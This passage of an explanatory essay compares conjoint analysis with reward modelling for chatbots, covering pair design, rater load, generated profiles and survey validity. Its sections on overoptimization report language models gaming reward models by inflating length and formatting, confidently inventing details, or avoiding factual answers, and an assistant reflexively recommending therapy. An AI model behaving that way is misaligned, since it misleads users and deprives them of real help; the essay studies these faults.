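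A developer ultimately cares about the chatbot, and some errors in a reward model affect it more than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion for language models trained with DPO. With n comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by roughly a constant times

(1/n) × tr(I · Σ⁻¹).

Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs provide about each parameter, I measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's responses, and tr sums the diagonal entries. D-efficiency treats imprecision in all part-worths alike, while this criterion penalizes it more where it would change the chatbot's behavior. The proof assumes that the language model can represent the best solution and that the pairs provide some information about every parameter. Both matrices depend on the unknown solution, so Han and colleagues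 calculate them from the starting model.

In their simulations, this approximation worked almost as well as knowing the solution. Pairing the responses that the starting model was most likely to write did badly and hardly improved with more data. They also selected 50 or 60 percent of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 rated the answers of language models trained on these pairs higher than those of models trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

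Both studies show better results from a given number of labels, but they don't directly show how many labels a developer would save by using the methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that optimal-design methods often approximate a neural reward model with a simpler one, and that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximation is. It adds that developers can select informative raters as well as informative pairs.

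Researchers have measured savings more directly for the simpler method of stopping data collection once the answer is clear. Doing this with ordinary significance tests raises the risk of false positives. Molitor and colleagues simulated conjoint studies of an attribute with no effect, checking the results after every ten respondents. By 2,500 respondents, about 35 percent of the studies had found a significant effect at some point, instead of the intended 5 percent. Their alternative uses wider confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. In simulations of typical conjoint studies, it often had a better than even chance of stopping early, and it often saved more than 25 percent of the planned sample on average. This method suits a study of whether raters like lists, but it is less useful for training a reward model, where there is no single effect to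 estimate.

### "None of these", best–worst and repeated questions

Many conjoint questions let respondents reject every profile, as the car example did. In the logit model, "none of these" is one more option with a utility of its own, which acts as a threshold of acceptability. Suppose that threshold is zero, and raters compare two responses to each of two prompts:

| Utilities of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Choose A if forced |
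|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 73% |

Two prompts can produce the same pattern of forced choices even when most raters find both responses to one of them unacceptable. Letting raters choose "neither" can reveal this difference. If raters apply the same standard of acceptability to every prompt, that standard gives all prompts a common zero point, which ordinary comparisons lack. "Neither" differs from "no preference", which a rater might choose between two excellent responses. However, a rater who chooses "neither" doesn't reveal which response is better, and may only be avoiding a hard decision. An interface can avoid both problems by asking which response is better and then whether that response is acceptable.

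In best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere devised in 1987, respondents pick the best and worst options in a set. With four options, this settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. Raters in Community Alignment already read four responses but picked only the best, which settles three pairs.

The information formula extends to larger sets, where p(1 − p)xxᵀ becomes the variance of the attributes across the options, weighted by the chance of choosing each. If four responses are equally good and two of them contain a list, picking the best provides 0.25 units of information about lists, the same as one even pair. Picking the worst of the remaining three adds 0.22 units without further reading. This assumes raters use the same part-worths for both choices, but they may reject responses for factual errors and choose among the rest by style. An analyst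 can check by estimating separate part-worths for the best and worst choices.

Conjoint researchers can also repeat a question later in the survey to measure consistency, which helps separate noise from differences in taste. Exactly even pairs are useless for this because even a careful rater repeats an answer only half the time. If a rater has a 90 percent chance of choosing one option in a pair, they will repeat their first choice 82 percent of the time, while a rater with the same tastes but half the scale will do so about 63 percent of the time.

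### How many comparisons per rater?

The median PRISM rater had six conversations, as the researchers had asked, and made 19 comparisons. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report medians of 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. PRISM's number of choices per person is in line with conjoint studies, where respondents typically answer ten to twenty questions, and Brauner's demonstration used only eight. But a conjoint study varies the same few attributes in every question, while PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts and the responses differed in ways that nobody planned. After the first turn, both responses came from the same model, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that they were more alike and received closer scores.

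Good design can't fully make up for too few comparisons per rater. A pair that differs by one unit on an attribute provides at most 0.25 units of information, so after n comparisons the standard error of one person's part-worth is at least 2/√n. That is 0.46 for 19 comparisons and 0.24 for 67. In Community Alignment, the weight on paragraphs varied the most across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If each pair differed by one standard deviation of that feature, the standard error of a rater's weight after 19 comparisons would be larger than the real variation between raters. Making the pairs differ by two standard deviations would halve the error.

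More comparisons take more time. PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, including the opening survey. Conjoint designers limit the number of attributes for similar reasons. Brauner's program allows at most six because respondents tire quickly beyond that. Raters could judge more pairs per hour if the prompts and responses were prepared in advance, but they would be reading about things they never asked. Community Alignment mixes the two approaches. It includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can compare raters on the same responses, as in a conjoint study.

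### Turning profiles into text

A respondent can compare two cars from a table of their attributes, but a rater has to read actual answers. A language model can produce these by rewriting a real answer one attribute at a time until every profile in the design has a version. The version whose attributes match the original's should also be a rewrite, as in the tests of reward models.

The researcher then has to check that nothing else changed. Suppose the language model introduces a factual error in one of every ten answers it shortens. For the invented raters, the estimated part-worth of conciseness would fall from 0.5 to about 0.34, because it would include part of the penalty for errors. A program can count words and lists, and a second language model can label correctness and tone without being shown which attribute the first was supposed to change. People should still read a sample, since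 both models may miss the same mistakes. Versions that fail can be rewritten, but discarding them would unbalance the design if some combinations fail more often than others.

Software for this kind of study is starting to appear. Brauner's open-source platform, GenerativeConjoint, sends each profile to a language model along with the researcher's general instructions, and the model writes a scenario of three to five sentences. The researcher can attach hints that only the model sees, for example that a "bright" screen is one people can use in direct sunlight. The platform can also generate images. In the demonstration, 55 people chose between drawings of care robots, and size was the most important attribute, at 41 percent.

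GenerativeConjoint has no automatic check that a text or picture matches its profile, so researchers have to inspect the results and regenerate the bad ones. It also creates only one text or picture per profile. If a profile's text contains an awkward phrase, every respondent who sees that profile reads the same phrase, and a larger sample won't average out its effect. Brauner suggests generating several versions of each profile and assigning them to respondents at random, which would let an analyst estimate how much the wording matters.

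## Where does the comparison with product choice break down?

A conjoint study usually ends with a forecast of how people would choose among products like those in the survey. A developer trains a language model to raise the estimated score. This training can produce responses unlike any that raters compared, so an estimation error too small to matter in a forecast can cause serious problems.

### How training magnifies a small error

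Suppose every extra 100 words lowers an answer's utility to raters by 0.05, but the reward model raises it by 0.05 instead. For two otherwise equal answers that differ by 100 words, the reward model predicts that the longer one will win 51 percent of the time, when the true figure is 49 percent. A market researcher could tolerate this error. Even an automated search for the best product combines only levels from the study, so the error can't grow.

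Training has no such limit. If the length of the starting model's answers follows a bell curve and is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, the best possible language model under a drift penalty of strength β changes average length by

(weight × variance of length) / β.

With a standard deviation of 100 words and a β of 0.01, answers become 500 words longer on average. Their score rises by 0.25 while their true utility falls by 0.25. Correctness has a much larger weight, but it has a maximum, so once most answers are right, further gains in score have to come from attributes that can still increase.

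*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes language models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The models' developers concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness.

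### Reward weights as prices

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to a firm and the reward model to its regulator. The reward for each attribute is a price, and the firm supplies whatever the regulator pays for. "Rent" is the part of the score that doesn't reflect true quality.

They trained small reward models, built on Qwen and Llama language models, on comparisons from a shared pool. They adjusted the amount of data until a Qwen and a Llama reward model each ranked 79.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained a Qwen and a Llama language model against each of these two reward models for 600 steps. As a proxy for true quality, they used the average score of two larger reward models, which had also labeled the comparisons.

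Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality. Quality stopped improving but didn't collapse, which the researchers attribute to the drift penalty.

To find out which behaviors the reward models rewarded, the researchers removed one behavior at a time from the responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unbacked gain when both models were Qwen, but at most 4 percent under the Llama reward model. Length accounted for an estimated 14 to 30 percent under both reward models, although this estimate is based on correlations and overlaps with formatting. In one case, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

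The researchers also asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and put 300 ordinary factual questions to the same models:

| Language model | Reward model used in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
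| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Two reward models with the same accuracy produced opposite faults in the language models trained against them. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, and language models trained against it made things up. Those trained against the Llama reward model, which gave higher scores to signs of diligence, explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

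Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion followed a different pattern. Both reward models scored it about the same as disagreement, although the larger models scored it much lower. Training hardly changed how often the language models agreed. This fits the formula above, in which training doesn't change an attribute with a weight of zero. A fault becomes more common when the reward model wrongly rewards it.

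The percentages may not apply to large chatbots judged by people, because the language models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and "true quality" was itself a score from reward models. However, a separate pair of judge models agreed with that score on about 86 percent of pairs.

When Wang, Du and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the unbacked share of the gain from 42 percent to 17 percent. They also tried audits, which replaced the reward model's score with the quality score for some responses and penalized those the reward model had scored much too high. With the average penalty held constant, auditing 20 percent of responses gave a win rate of 71.4 percent over the starting model, while auditing 2 percent gave 67.2 percent, barely more than the 66.6 percent without audits. A general penalty on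 length lowered the win rate to 60.4 percent. Audits require a better measure of quality than the reward model, which for a real chatbot probably means careful and expensive human review.

### Average effects depend on the other attributes

Training also changes which attributes appear together. In the earlier example, the additive weight on confidence was zero when half of the answers were right and +0.36 when 80 percent were. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, derive a general rule for such changes. If attributes interact only in pairs, the average effect of one attribute changes by

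the sum of (interaction × change in how common the other level is).

For confidence, that is 1.2 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.36.

Of the conjoint articles that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed in political science journals from 2014 to 2018, 88 percent made every level of an attribute equally likely, regardless of how common it is in reality. One such study asked 1,583 people to choose between hypothetical political candidates with 13 attributes. Being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (−0.09 percentage points). But two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 actual Republican legislators. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble the real Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. The same weighting made little difference for presidential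 candidates, because the effect of gender barely depended on their other attributes.

Political scientists can look up what legislators are like, but a developer can't look up the responses of a language model that doesn't exist yet, and the reward weights help determine those responses. Suppose the developer estimates the weight of +0.36 when 80 percent of answers are right. Training on that weight could lead the model to answer obscure questions it used to decline, until only half of its answers are right and the correct average weight is zero.

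A reward model that has learned the interaction still needs enough examples of each combination, though it doesn't need a new average. Reweighting old data is a poor substitute for those examples. Suppose 50 of 1,000 judged responses contain an invented citation, but 90 percent of responses do after training. To match the new mix, each of the 50 needs a weight of 18 and each of the others about 0.1. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then about 62 responses. Reweighting couldn't help at all if none of the 1,000 had contained an invented citation.

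One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current language model's outputs. Wang, Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating the whole cycle of data collection and training reduced overoptimization, though each round helped less than the one before.

### Attributes that nobody listed or can see

A conjoint researcher decides which attributes to show, and this choice affects the results. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) model a person's weights on the attributes they consider as summing to one. If all the weights are equal, an attribute gets a third of the total in a study with three attributes but only a twelfth in a real decision with twelve. Studies with few attributes therefore exaggerate effects. In the model, a striking difference on one attribute can also draw attention away from the others, which can reverse the sign of an effect.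 Data from existing studies and new preregistered experiments supported the model's predictions, including that effects shrink or reverse as the number of attributes grows.

In ordinary preference data, raters read the whole response, so a quality can influence their choice even if no researcher thought of it. The exaggeration is more likely when a researcher rewrites answers to differ in two or three attributes, or when a judge works through a rubric.

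Qualities that raters can't see are a harder problem. When a conjoint card states a drug's success rate, the respondent accepts it, but a rater has to work out whether an answer is true. If raters miss enough confident errors, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to favor those errors.

Correct labels may not be enough either. In the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, the models that labeled the training pairs gave much lower scores to answers that repeated a user's mistake. The small reward models trained on those labels didn't learn to penalize such answers, perhaps because few of the training prompts contained a false premise. A developer could copy the conjoint card and show raters a fact-check result beside each response. That would deal with errors that raters miss, but the developer would still need prompts that produce such errors.

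### Do survey answers match real choices?

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a long-running American survey. In 2016, people under 65 estimated their chance of working in two years' time if their health were good and if it were poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people had actually done by 2018 were smaller.

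People in poor health may differ in other ways that affect whether they work, so estimates from real choices could be biased too. Méango and colleagues therefore used the stated answers to group similar people, then compared real choices within groups. The result stayed close to the estimate from real choices alone, so hypothetical bias was probably the larger problem. Their method suggests that researchers can still use biased answers to learn how people differ.

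Survey experiments can match real behavior well. Fu and Li cite a study by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto in which they did, and suggest that this was because respondents considered nearly the same information in both settings. Fu and Li also cite a case in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor.

Marketing researchers reduce the bias with incentive-aligned tasks, in which respondents' answers can affect what they receive. In a 2005 study by Min Ding and colleagues, diners at a Chinese restaurant chose between dinner specials. Some knew they would get, and pay for, a meal based on their answers, and those answers predicted later choices better than hypothetical ones did.

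Raters of AI responses read the actual response, so their choice is less hypothetical than picking a car from a table, but they rarely have to act on the advice or run the code. PRISM gave choices a small consequence by having raters continue the conversation with the model whose first response they had scored highest. Arena voters ask their own questions and may need the answers.

Raters may also answer a different question from the one the developer intended. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, cites experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Such answers are more like votes on how AI should behave than choices of a product.

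Some answers may reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. The researchers expect similar problems when raters judge unfamiliar questions of value, but not when one response is clearly better. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points out of 100.

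The reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't show which verdicts are right, because inconsistent raters may also hold different views from consistent ones. Consistency doesn't guarantee validity. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and a developer could mistake their different readings of the word for different tastes.

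### Training raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the assumed model, whereas researchers usually change the model. Their participants watched pairs of short paths in a simple driving game, in which each move lost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. Under one model, people prefer the path with more points so far, while under another they prefer the path with better decisions, such as heading for the goal even if the path ends before reaching it.

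The researchers tried to move participants toward each model in several ways:

| Intervention | Choices fit "more points" better | Choices fit "better decisions" better |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number on screen | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | Yes | Not clearly |

The question "Which path do you prefer?" was reworded as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the groups that saw on-screen numbers had about 40 people each. The other groups had nine or ten, so an unclear result there may only mean the sample was too small.

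In most cases the researchers also recovered a better reward function from the changed choices. An exception was when they taught people to count points. Those people's choices fit the points model better, but the learned reward often led to worse driving, which the researchers attribute to a weakness of the model.

For single chatbot responses, these two models largely coincide, so the results are more relevant to AI agents that act over many steps. The researchers could also check the learned reward because they had told participants how the game was scored. Developers can't check a reward learned from chatbot raters this way, and training the raters to apply a rule could replace their preferences with the developer's.

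### Language models as respondents

Developers often use language models instead of human raters, and some conjoint researchers have begun to do the same. Hung and colleagues replicated conjoint experiments with simulated respondents, giving each one the demographic details of a real respondent and the same questions. The simulated responses matched people's choices on single attribute levels but not on whole profiles. No model matched individual respondents' choices closely enough to pass the researchers' threshold in any experiment where they could test this.

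The estimated effects often had the right sign, but typical errors frequently exceeded 5 percentage points, which is about the median effect in well-known conjoint studies. Switching to another language model often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would. A reward needs the right effect sizes as well as the right signs, because the sizes determine which trade-offs a chatbot learns to make. Hung and colleagues deliberately used affordable models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, so current models may do better.

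More information about each person might also help. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built "digital twins" of 200 Reddit users by giving GPT-5.1 search access to each user's past posts. They tested the twins on 163 comparisons that users had made in writing, such as one type of monitor panel against another. Each twin predicted the user's preference using only earlier posts. The paper reports 87.7 percent accuracy, but its count of 149 correct answers would make it 91.4 percent.

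Xuan and colleagues then had the twins make 3,200 choices between complete monitors and estimated part-worths from those choices. They didn't ask the real users to make the same choices, so it is unclear whether the twins weigh attributes against each other as those users would. The published coefficients also suggest that the twins favored one of the two positions, choosing it in at least 62 percent of evenly matched pairs.

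Adding more artificial answers can't correct such biases. Suppose a list has a part-worth of −0.3 for people and +0.3 for a language model. Pooling 50 answers from each gives an estimate of about zero. With 950 answers from the language model, the estimate is about +0.27, and its narrow confidence interval makes the wrong estimate look precise. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, found this pattern in a study of COVID-19 vaccine preferences. When they added more artificial answers to 50 human ones, the estimates got worse for most language models.

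Their solution is to have people and a language model answer some of the same questions. A statistical model fitted to these answers predicts the human answer from the language model's answer and the attributes of the options. Its predictions then replace the language model's remaining answers. In the vaccine study, this method gave the same accuracy with 24.9 to 79.8 percent less human data. The same correction could apply to AI judges of chatbot responses, but developers would have to keep collecting human answers as training changed what the chatbot wrote.
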